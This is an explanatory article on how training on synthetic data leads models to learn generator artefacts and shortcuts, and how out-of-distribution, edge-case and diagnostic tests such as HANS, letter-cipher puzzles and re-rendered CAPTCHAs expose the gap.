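# Testing models on rare and out-of-distribution inputs to reveal overfitting to synthetic data

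## What synthetic data teaches by accident, and how a different test shows it

Synthetic data are training examples that come from a generator (a template, a simulator or a generative model) instead of from people or the world. Developers use them where real examples are scarce, private or expensive to label. A bank that wants to sort customer messages can fill in a sentence template ten thousand times, a carmaker can render street scenes in a simulator, and a chatbot company can have an existing language model write questions and answers. The practice often helps. *Unveiling the Flaws* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small language model's average over six benchmarks rose from 25.5 to 32.7 after further training on 300 billion tokens (word pieces), 2% of them from question-and-answer pairs written by OpenAI's GPT-4.

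A generator also leaves unintended regularities in its examples. Suppose the bank's template for complaints usually opens with "Unfortunately". The word is then a good sign of a complaint in the training data but a weak one in real mail. A regularity that comes from the generator and does not hold in the inputs the model will receive in use is called an artefact. A model that sorts messages by an artefact is following a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers on the training data by using a feature that is not what the task is about.

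Shortcuts predate the present wave of synthetic data and arise with real data too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, so the network learned to classify the shapes by their position. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays that did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates of the disease differ between hospitals.

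Both failures appeared only under a particular kind of test. An in-distribution test uses unseen examples made by the same process as the training data, usually a random part of the data set aside before training. The network passed such a test on new star pictures with stars in the usual corners. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples made by a different process, or examples that differ from the training data in a specified way. When tested on pictures with the shapes in other positions, the network did no better than random guessing. An edge case is a valid input that is rare in the training data or absent from it, such as a cow on a beach for a classifier that has only seen cows on grass, or a complaint that opens by thanking the bank. The UK Statistics Authority points out in *Data Quality and Bias* that such outliers can matter more than ordinary data points, and that synthetic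 data may lack them.

Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting" only for rules that fit the training examples but fail even on an in-distribution test, as when a model memorises individual examples. A model that overfits to synthetic data has instead learned the generator's patterns, and it passes the held-out test because the same generator made the test examples.

Training can settle on a shortcut even when a correct rule is available. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a predictor that agrees with the correct rule on every input in the training domain and has a shorter description. In one of its examples, the task is to decide whether two points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. If every connected pair in the training data is also an opposite pair, checking whether the points are connected gives all the right answers and takes less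 computation. A learning procedure that favours simple rules will pick this check, since no training example contradicts it.

### Where artefacts come from

The most obvious source is a fixed template. Chen and colleagues compared the GPT-4 pairs with ordinary web pages, books and code, and found that words such as "question", "answer" and "summary" were heavily over-represented in the pairs, because these followed a uniform layout. After fine-tuning into chat assistants, the model trained on the pairs followed instructions somewhat less well than the one trained without them. On the stricter of two scores from FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, it scored 24.0, against 27.6 for the other model. The difference on a second test, MT-Bench, was tiny (5.39 against 5.45). The damage was modest and came alongside the large benchmark gains.

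Generative models can repeat themselves even without a template. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave language models the instructions that crowd workers had received for a well-known dataset of sentence pairs. The instructions ask the writer to read a premise and add one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. When GPT-4 wrote a false sentence, it very often put the people in the premise in a swimming pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times among roughly 134,000 training pairs, and 92% of the uses of "swimming" are in sentences labelled "contradiction". Proebsting and Poliak then trained classifiers that saw the added sentence but not the premise, which should make the task nearly impossible. The classifiers reached 86–96% accuracy on the machine-written datasets and 72% on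 the human-written original, so the added sentences often revealed the label in both, but more often in the machine-written ones.

These habits go beyond a few favourite phrases. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model had rephrased or translated the texts, so paraphrasing synthetic data is a weak remedy. Sun and colleagues add that a model trained on such text can inherit the habits. The risk is greatest when only one class of examples comes from a machine. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) gives the example of a classifier for claims worth fact-checking, which may learn to separate synthetic from human text if all its "not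 worth checking" examples are generated.

Synthetic data also does harm by leaving out rare cases, because generators favour typical outputs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this widely known. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process across generations of models, each of which learns from data its predecessor produced. The models first lose the tails of the distribution, meaning the improbable events, and late in the process their output bears little resemblance to the original data.

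Finite samples are enough to cause the early stage of model collapse. An item that makes up a share π of the data is missing from a sample of n items with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. For a phrase with a share of one in 10,000 and a sample of 10,000, that is about 37%. If the phrase is missing, a model that copies the frequencies it sees will give it probability zero, and it cannot return in any later generation. Shumailov and colleagues showed the effect by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own continuations. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage on medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

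*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) separates the loss due to sampling from the loss due to selection. Le trained a simple word-counting model on a book, then on its own samples for twelve generations, and tracked the words outside the thousand most frequent. Four in five of them disappeared. A calculation that only redraws words from the previous generation's counts predicted the losses to within 0.03 throughout, so rare words can vanish even when the model makes no errors. With 10% fresh text per generation, about half of the rare words survived, and with 30%, three quarters did. Le then repeated the experiment with OPT-125m and added a filter of the sort developers use to raise quality. Selecting for plausible text removed edge cases: when Le kept the half of the samples that the model rated most likely, 5% of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with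 57% for a random half.

These are small models in closed loops, which few developers would run on purpose, and most of the cases in later sections involve a single round of generation. But in Le's unfiltered OPT-125m experiment, about a quarter of the rare words were already gone after the first copy. A generator also doesn't supply variety that its own training data lacked. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) describes image generators that brought little or no gain over conventional augmentation where real images were sparse.

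In medicine, rare findings are often the ones that matter. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained successive models only on synthetic radiology reports. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the reports they sampled. On a separate set of clinical notes, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, rose 45-fold on authentic notes. Meanwhile, the models became more confident on text they had generated, so a test on data like their training data would have shown an improvement.

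### A worked example

Suppose half the messages the bank's classifier sees are complaints, in both the synthetic data and real mail. The word "Unfortunately" agrees with the label when it appears in a complaint or is absent from any other message. Word and label agree in 95% of synthetic messages but only 50% of real ones, so in real mail the word carries no information about whether a message is a complaint.

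Suppose there are three models. The first looks only for the word. The second reads the message and is right 95% of the time on any kind of message. The third looks only for the word in a random half of the messages and reads the others.

| Test set | Word and label agree | Word only | Half and half | Reads the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic messages | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
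| Real messages | 50% | 50% | 72.5% | 95% |
| Messages where word and label always disagree | 0% | 0% | 47.5% | 95% |

Let w be the share of messages on which a model uses the word, a the rate at which the word and label agree in the test set, and c the model's accuracy when it reads the message instead. Its expected score is w·a + (1 − w)·c. On held-out synthetic data, a and c are both 0.95, so w cancels and the score is 95% however much the model depends on the word. A larger held-out set would only measure that 95% more precisely. In real models a and c won't match this closely, but the tester still can't find w, because c is also unknown and one score can't determine two unknowns.

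The last row helps explain why the model fails, which the real messages cannot do. Random guessing would also score 50% on real mail, so that score doesn't reveal the cause. A score of 0% is far below chance, and a model gets there only by following the word consistently. A test set on which one named shortcut gives the wrong answer is a diagnostic set. The held-out synthetic data already contains a small one, made up of the 5% of messages where word and label disagree. But the tester must already suspect the word to pick those messages out, and a stricter template would produce none.

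### The CAPTCHA recognisers of 2017

CAPTCHAs are puzzles of distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated visitors. In *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017) trained networks to read them without access to the programs that drew the real ones. They wrote their own renderer, which could produce unlimited labelled images and imitated seven styles by varying the characters, fonts, letter spacing, deformation and noise. On new images from the same renderer, the network for Wikipedia's style read 93.6% correctly and the network for Facebook's style read 91.0%.

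Then they collected 500 real CAPTCHAs from each of the two sites and labelled them by hand. They described the recognition rate as "practically zero".

To find out how small a difference could cause this, they made changes to the synthetic Wikipedia images that a person would hardly notice. Adding faint random noise to each pixel cut the rate from 93.6% to 24.0%. Changing the letter spacing by one pixel instead cut it to 65.2%. The noise result is weaker evidence of overfitting to the renderer, because image networks of that period often failed on noisy images whatever their training data. Letter spacing is a setting of the renderer, so the drop there suggests that the network had come to depend on exact settings.

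Le and colleagues then added elastic distortions to the generator, stretching and bending the synthetic images irregularly until they varied more than the real ones. Networks trained on these images read 81% of the real Wikipedia CAPTCHAs and 42% of the Facebook ones, and the small alterations no longer made the Wikipedia network fail. They conjecture that a generator that is too broad does less harm than one that is narrow and slightly inaccurate, because the broad one covers the real inputs. The 42% result may also reflect other differences between the synthetic and real images, such as fonts that the renderer did not reproduce.

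### Three explanations of a gap

The gap is the score on the familiar test minus the score on the new one. In the CAPTCHA experiment it exceeded 90 points. Overfitting to synthetic patterns can cause a gap, but two other things can too.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. It inflates the score on the familiar test because the model has already seen the answers, and a new test removes that advantage. A generator can cause contamination by reproducing test questions it has memorised, but its style plays no part in this. To check for such copying, Proebsting and Poliak measured how many words each machine-written sentence shared with its human-written counterpart. They found little overlap, then read through thousands of examples to rule out paraphrase. Contamination cannot explain the CAPTCHA case, because the renderer drew every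 familiar test image afresh.

Lack of ability is harder to rule out. The new inputs may be more difficult, and a model may also rely on a shortcut because it cannot do the task, in which case both explanations are true. The most useful evidence comes from changing the data and keeping the rest of the method the same. Broader synthetic images took the CAPTCHA networks from almost nothing to 81% on Wikipedia's puzzles, so such networks were evidently able to read them. Chen and colleagues have a similar result for text. After they made their model unlearn the patterns of the GPT-4 pairs and repeated the same fine-tuning, its strict FollowBench score went from 24.0 back up to 27.9. Another 300 billion tokens of ordinary text had raised it only to 25.2.

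An average score can combine the effects of these causes. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, estimated a model's mastery of separate skills in school arithmetic before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. Several already strong skills, such as solving problems about money, improved, while some weak ones, such as algebra, got weaker. They argue that repetitive data should be made more varied and weak skills should be trained with targeted examples, but that a capability the model never acquired in its original training is much harder to add afterwards.

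## Planted patterns: experiments in which the training data is fully known

Researchers can more easily tell overfitting from contamination and lack of ability when they write the training data themselves. They can plant an artefact, and they know which test inputs are new because they know which examples taught the model the task. One group did this in 2025 by tying the grammar of a sentence to its subject matter, and another did it the same year by teaching models to solve letter puzzles from a small, very regular set of worked examples.

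### Sentence structure as a clue to the answer

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, started from facts in Wikipedia. Each fact links two terms, such as Catalonia and Spain, by a relation, such as "country", "occupation" or "genre". They gave every relation its own syntactic template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The "country" template is verb, adverb, participle, "to", verb, article, adjective, noun, preposition, as in "Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Spain". They wrote two sentences by hand, used the language model Claude Sonnet to produce the rest, and corrected the results. They kept the wording vague to avoid words like "located", which could reveal the relation.

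The researchers used 21,606 such examples to fine-tune OLMo-2, a family of open language models, at sizes of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The models had already been pretrained on three trillion tokens, so the researchers controlled only the fine-tuning data.

The test separated grammar from subject by putting a pair into the template of an unrelated relation. In the "genre" template, for instance, the prompt becomes "Catalonia – in the most straightforward terms – evidently shares an established relationship with", and the right completion is still "Spain". Shaib and colleagues also varied the words within each template. The table shows the variants of the "country" template, with the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model's average accuracy over all relations.

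| Variant | Example prompt | Pair in its own template | Pair in another relation's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Catalonia is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Catalonia is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | 93% | 56% |
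| Random words, same parts of speech | Catalonia operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Catalonia and … | 84% | 50% |

The gap was 54 points on the trained wording. It ranged from 41 to 57 points across the six models (three sizes, with and without instruction tuning), and the largest models did no better than the smallest.

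Memorised facts cannot explain this, because a model that had stored "Catalonia goes with Spain" would give that answer in any template. Shaib and colleagues print a sample of errors on pairs that the 7-billion-parameter model completed correctly in each pair's own template, so ignorance can't explain it either. The wrong answers often suit the borrowed template. In the template for "instance of", the model completed Catalonia with "province" and the French department of Tarn-et-Garonne with "river".

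The evidence that grammar alone has this effect is weaker. Shaib and colleagues give the example of a model that still answered "France" when they replaced "Where is Paris located?" with "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". But their fine-tuned models rarely did anything like that. With random words in the right grammatical slots, accuracy was at most 28%, even in a pair's own template. The paraphrases in the last row of the table drop the trained structure, yet accuracy still fell from 84% to 50% when the paraphrase came from another relation, so the vocabulary must have carried some of the association too. The high score on antonyms is also weaker evidence than it looks, at least for the "country" template, because the antonyms barely change its meaning; lacking a detachment is close to having an association.

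The wording is also vague. "Catalonia has a fundamental association with" does not specify which fact is wanted, and in the training data the template was often the best clue. A model that answers "province" has arguably done what it was trained to do. The experiment therefore shows that models readily learn a planted link between sentence pattern and type of answer, and that they follow it even when it leads to the wrong answer, but it doesn't show that they would still follow it if the question clearly asked for the country.

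Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behavior in finished models, using a public instruction dataset with a fixed set of question templates. On questions about the sentiment of a text, reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% in familiar templates and 48% in unfamiliar ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they cannot confirm that the model was trained on this dataset. For both models, they had no record of which templates went with which examples, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. This weakens both comparisons, because a template that a model gets wrong for reasons unrelated to familiarity also counts as unfamiliar, and the model will probably get the reworded version wrong too.

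Other evidence on sentence structure is correlational. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) reports that the school mathematics problems language models get wrong tend to have more complex syntax, although the link was weak in a collection where all the problems were simply phrased.

### Letter puzzles with written steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, went further and trained models from scratch, using only the puzzles as training data. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

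A puzzle consists of a four-letter string and a list of operations. There are 456,976 possible strings (26⁴) and two main operations. The cipher replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The rotation moves the first letter to the end.

For example, a puzzle might give the string APPL with the instruction to apply the cipher and then the rotation. The cipher turns A into N, both Ps into C and L into Y, which gives NCCY. The rotation moves the N to the end, which gives CCYN. A training example contains the puzzle, the intermediate string NCCY with the name of the remaining operation, and the answer CCYN. A program can generate any number of these examples and check every step of a model's solution.

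The main model was tiny, with four layers and about 68,000 parameters. It scored 100% on puzzles of the kind it had trained on.

### New combinations and new letters

Two operations, a cipher and a rotation, can be combined into four ordered pairs. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on three of them (cipher–rotation, rotation–cipher and rotation–rotation) and tested it on the fourth, cipher–cipher. The model had seen the cipher in both positions, yet the share of fully correct solutions fell from 100% to at most 1%. A model trained only on cipher–rotation got none right. A related test produced a few correct answers, but these were coincidences. For example, the trained pair and the new one both turn ANAN into ANAN.

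Some of the other zeros were unavoidable. One model was trained only on rotation–rotation and tested on cipher–cipher, but nothing in its training data showed what the cipher does. Another was trained on strings from the first half of the alphabet and tested on letters from the second half. It had never seen what the cipher does to an N, so its failure on the cipher is weak evidence about shortcuts. The informative results come from tests where the model had seen all the parts, including one with familiar letters in new arrangements, where accuracy also dropped to zero.

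A small amount of further training on the new combination restored performance, so limited capacity isn't the explanation. Zhao and colleagues regard such training as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar inputs. When they repeated it with unfamiliar strings, the added examples helped much less if they differed from the test strings in the positions of three letters than if they were closer.

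### New lengths

The model trained on four-letter strings solved no puzzles with two, three, five or six letters. When asked to apply the cipher and the rotation to the five-letter string IGLLQ, it gave a four-letter answer, TYYV, instead of the correct TYYDV.

A network of this type learns a code for each position in its input, and a longer puzzle extends into positions that had no training. This partly explains the poor performance on longer strings, but not on shorter ones. When Zhao and colleagues packed the training puzzles together and cut them into segments, so that the model encountered more varied lengths, performance on new lengths improved. This suggests that the uniform data was at least partly responsible.

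The number of operations mattered just as much. A model trained to apply a cipher twice was asked to apply it once to AABD. The correct answer is NNOQ, but the model wrote a string of eight letters as its working and then answered AABD. That would be correct for two ciphers, since two shifts of 13 places restore every letter. When Zhao and colleagues mixed one-step and two-step puzzles, a larger share of one-step examples raised accuracy on one-step puzzles and lowered it on two-step ones.

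### New prompt formats

To test the effect of format, Zhao and colleagues altered between 5% and 30% of the prompt by inserting a meaningless symbol, deleting parts of the prompt, replacing parts with the symbol, or doing all three. Accuracy fell steadily as they altered more of the prompt. Changes to the letters and the operations reduced accuracy the most.

Deletion and replacement are poor tests of overfitting because they destroy information. If a symbol replaced one of the letters in APPL, a person couldn't recover the original answer either. Insertion keeps every letter and operation, so a solver could still get the answer by skipping the stray symbol. Yet insertion caused the largest drop, so the model evidently depended on the exact layout of its training examples.

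### When the steps and the answer disagree

In the tests on new combinations, the written working and the final answer often did not match. A model trained only on the cipher followed by a rotation was asked to apply the cipher twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC as the intermediate string. It then wrote that the remaining operation was a rotation, as it had been in every training example, and answered HFCU instead of HUSP. A careful reader could catch this error by comparing the written step with the question.

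Zhao and colleagues saw a more extreme split after adding a third operation, string reversal. They tested a model on two reversals after training it on the other three combinations of rotation and reversal. All of its intermediate strings were right, but only 9% of its final answers were.

A model can also reach the right answer through steps that don't match the question. The cipher and the rotation give the same result in either order, so APPL becomes CCYN by way of either NCCY or PPLA. A model that knows only one order can therefore answer correctly when asked for the other. A test that scored only answers would count this as success on a new task. With rotation and reversal, where the order does matter, training on one order and testing on the other gave 0% accuracy for both steps and answers.

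Zhao and colleagues found a similar contradiction in ordinary language. When they asked Google's Gemini whether the United States was founded in a leap year, it replied that 1776 is divisible by 4 and so is a leap year, then concluded that the founding fell in a normal year. This is a single anecdote, and nobody outside Google can say what training data led to this answer.

They also offer a theorem to tie the results together. In the form they prove, with probability 1 − δ,

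expected test loss ≤ average training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here B is the largest possible loss on one example, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The inequality gives an upper limit on the loss, so a large Δ doesn't imply a large loss. A program that actually carried out the operations would have zero loss at any Δ. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so the evidence for brittleness has to come from the experiments.

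### Do such small models represent large ones?

A toy network trained on letter strings may tell us little about large language models. Goedecke raises this objection in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, arguing that reasoning only emerges in models much larger than this one, which he puts at about 600,000 parameters. He also objects that the task, applying a cipher, is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and backtracking from mistakes, which models do in human language with words like "wait". He adds that people also struggle outside the areas they know, so failing there doesn't make a model's reasoning fake.

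Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and saw the same failures, although larger models learned the familiar puzzles faster. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, and both reached 100% on familiar puzzles.

| Test after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
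| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% of the prompt damaged | 32.3% | 10.0% |

This answers the narrow version of the objection, since pretraining and a hundred thousand times more parameters did not prevent the failure. But the models were fine-tuned heavily, for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about three million puzzles in a single rigid format. Before fine-tuning, their answers were random. The operations were bare labels whose meaning the models could learn only from those puzzles. The experiment is a fair model of heavy fine-tuning on narrow synthetic data, but a poor guide to what the original models would do if someone explained the cipher in a sentence. Zhao and colleagues accept that their setting may not capture the richness of natural language.

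### Later work on new combinations

Narrow training data is one likely reason for the near-total failures. The letter models saw one to three combinations of operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reviews controlled studies in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, generalised to many unseen combinations. In one study, larger models and more data produced this ability once the training tasks covered enough of the possibilities, but another found that coverage alone is not always enough. The CAPTCHA recognisers similarly improved when their renderer drew more varied images.

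The training method also matters. Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate worked solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning a model produces its own attempts and gets a reward for correct ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a pretrained model, to write programs that simulate objects bouncing in a box. On unseen combinations of skills, such as a box that both rotates and moves, its success rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models generalised to larger sets of numbers and to expressions with unfamiliar structures.

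These tasks differ from the letter puzzles, so they don't overturn the original result, but they do show that language models don't inevitably fail on new combinations.

However, reinforcement learning seems to extend a skill only when the model has already seen some examples of it. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if the worked examples included some two-part chains, but brought no improvement if they included only single problems, even though the models could solve each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

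*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result on string puzzles with four operations in a row. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A warm-up on composed examples reached about 40% on puzzles drawn from all 21 operations. Reinforcement learning after the warm-up raised this to about 50%, with half as much training text as the run without the warm-up. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also studies string puzzles and treats composed worked examples and reinforcement learning as complementary.

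Even the successful models did poorly on some inputs. Park and colleagues found persistent weakness on one family of lopsided expressions, although the models handled other expressions of the same depth well. In the bouncing-object experiment, accuracy stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

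## Sentence inference: a test set aimed at one known shortcut

Shaib and colleagues tested for a link they had planted themselves, but a tester using someone else's data has to guess what the shortcut might be. One widely used diagnostic set built on such a guess is for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Each example in this task has two sentences and a label. The label is "entailment" if the first sentence, the premise, makes the second one true, "contradiction" if it makes it false, and "neutral" if it does neither. "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" entails "There are two women outdoors" and contradicts "There are two women in the living room". Developers can use models trained on such pairs to check whether a chatbot's claim follows from its source. MultiNLI, a standard training set, has about 393,000 pairs. Its premises come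 from fiction, formal texts and conversations, and crowd workers wrote the second sentences.

### Three rules that usually work

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI answered "entailment" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. This rule usually works on MultiNLI. Among pairs whose second sentence contains only words from the first, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation only in the first sentence ("I don't care" followed by "I care"), so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation and keep the word-reuse rule.

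To test their suspicion, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a diagnostic set of 30,000 pairs. It covers three versions of the rule, each a special case of the one before. For each version, the table gives a pair on which that version is wrong, along with BERT's accuracy. BERT is a language model from Google, which they fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

| Heuristic | Second sentence supposedly follows if it is … | Pair where this is wrong | BERT where the rule is right | BERT where the rule is wrong |
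|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | built from words in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

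BERT scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. HANS merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so chance is 50%, and BERT's average of about 55% over all of HANS looks like guessing. Only the split between the last two columns shows that BERT was following the rule. Three older models showed the same pattern.

McCoy and colleagues filled in ten templates for each heuristic, five where it works and five where it fails. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise.

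The pairs are harder than MultiNLI's, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the scores. On a sample of the pairs, three linguists got 97% right and crowd workers got 76%, and the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first. BERT could also learn the task, scoring 100% on every part of HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to its training data.

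That repair itself used synthetic data, and it introduced a new artefact. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added pairs, BERT still handled several of those templates correctly. But it mislabelled every pair in which a passive premise entails the second sentence, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". The added data still contained many passive premises labelled "non-entailment", and McCoy and colleagues think BERT had learned to give that answer for every passive premise.

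### Does model-written data make the shortcut worse?

The shortcut that HANS tests came from human-written data. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested whether model-written data would strengthen it. They reasoned that synthetic data is less varied than the original, so it should amplify the generator's existing heuristics. They therefore expected a classifier trained on it to improve on MultiNLI, the general task, but get worse on HANS, which they call the blind spot.

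The generator and the classifier were both copies of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned the generator on MultiNLI to write a sentence pair for a given label. It produced about 1.8 million usable pairs, which they did not filter for quality. They then prepared six versions of the classifier, initially trained on between zero and 391,722 MultiNLI pairs.

Each version received further training on up to 73,080 pairs of one kind. Some runs used original MultiNLI pairs, some used a random sample of the synthetic pairs, and others used synthetic pairs chosen so that every entailed pair fitted the lexical overlap rule and no other pair did.

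Zhang and Pavlick plot the accuracies as curves without printing values, so their results show the direction of an effect more clearly than its size. When the classifier had little initial training, synthetic pairs, if there were enough of them, improved its MultiNLI score about as much as original pairs did. Neither kind helped significantly when the classifier had a lot of initial training.

The predicted pattern, a rising MultiNLI score with a falling HANS score, appeared only for the classifier that started with 20,000 MultiNLI pairs. The classifier that started with all of MultiNLI also lost a fair amount on HANS, but the decline was not steady, and Zhang and Pavlick treat it as inconclusive. They describe their hypothesis as not fully supported. Still, in most settings, original pairs raised HANS scores more than synthetic pairs, or lowered them less.

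The deliberately biased pairs had a much stronger effect, driving accuracy towards zero on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads. The experiment could therefore detect reinforcement of the shortcut, and ordinary synthetic data produced much less of it.

Zhang and Pavlick's counts suggest why. Overlap was more than twice as common among the synthetic entailed pairs as among the original ones (3.9% against 1.6%). But it was also about twice as common among the pairs with other labels. Applying their percentages to the largest training sets gives roughly these numbers:

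| Training set of 73,080 pairs | Overlap pairs that support the rule | Overlap pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Original MultiNLI | 400 | 45 |
| Random synthetic | 940 | 90 |
| Deliberately biased synthetic | 24,360 | 0 |

The generator had also copied the exceptions, pairs with overlap but no entailment. Overlap was more common in the synthetic pairs but hardly more reliable as a clue, since it predicted entailment about 90% of the time in the original pairs and 91% in the synthetic ones.

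HANS scores can vary a lot between training runs, so the smaller changes call for some caution. In *UNMASK* (2026), three ordinary runs of BERT averaged 9.5% on the lexical overlap pairs where the rule fails, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Zhang and Pavlick do not mention repeating their runs. They also suggest that their result may not extend to other biases or to larger generators, and that training on a mixture of original and synthetic data might give different results.

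The choice of generator probably matters. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) first tried a model with 3 billion parameters, but its entailed sentences were often just part of the premise, and such examples reinforce the overlap rule. They switched to a model with 540 billion parameters and generated about 685,000 pairs in 38 kinds of text, from recipes to legal documents. A small classifier trained on these pairs did about 7% better on average, over eleven unfamiliar test sets, than one trained on the best existing dataset. A manual check of newer synthetic data in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) still found entailed sentences that almost repeated the premise, as well as contradictions that depended on a single opposite word.

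### Guessing the label from one sentence

Overlap depends on both sentences, but the second sentence, called the hypothesis, can also give away the label by itself, as in the synthetic pairs where GPT-4 repeatedly wrote about people in swimming pools. A hypothesis-only test checks for this by hiding the first sentence, the premise, from the classifier.

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, an earlier version of the study described above, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) also tested each classifier on sentences by other writers. With three labels, guessing would score about 33%.

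| Writer of the training sentences | Accuracy on the same writer's sentences | Accuracy on crowd workers' sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 65% |
| Llama-2-70B | 91% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 51% |
| Crowd workers | 72% | 72% |

The drop of 31 to 35 points for the three language models means that many of the clues in their sentences don't hold in human writing. Some of these clues came from the prompt. "Someone" appeared 4,092 times in the Llama sentences, always with the label "neutral", and the prompt's example of a neutral sentence contained the word. Other clues also appear in human writing. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences but 72% on new ones by crowd workers, so GPT-4 had apparently reproduced some human habits in a stronger form.

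Proebsting and Poliak found that simple classifiers using only the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each model-written dataset, while the equivalent classifier for human-written sentences barely beat always choosing the most common label.

These results show that the clues exist, but a model that sees both sentences may not use them. A hypothesis-only classifier has to use them because it has no other information. Researchers disagree about how much such clues harm ordinary models.

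### How an artefact can leave the HANS score unchanged

HANS sentences are about judges, actors and doctors who see, pay or advise one another. A model that had learned to answer "contradiction" whenever it read "swimming" would rarely, if ever, encounter that word in HANS. Its HANS score could stay the same or even improve while the rule caused errors on real sentences about swimmers.

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) raised a model's HANS score by training it on model-written data that had artefacts of its own. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write new pairs patterned on MultiNLI pairs that a trained classifier had found ambiguous. They kept the new pairs that the classifier was undecided about and had crowd workers label each one. In the resulting 107,885 pairs, some words, such as "second" and "was", correlated with particular labels for no obvious reason.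 Yet RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, scored 89.3% on HANS after training on these pairs, compared with 78.1% after training on MultiNLI, which is about four times larger.

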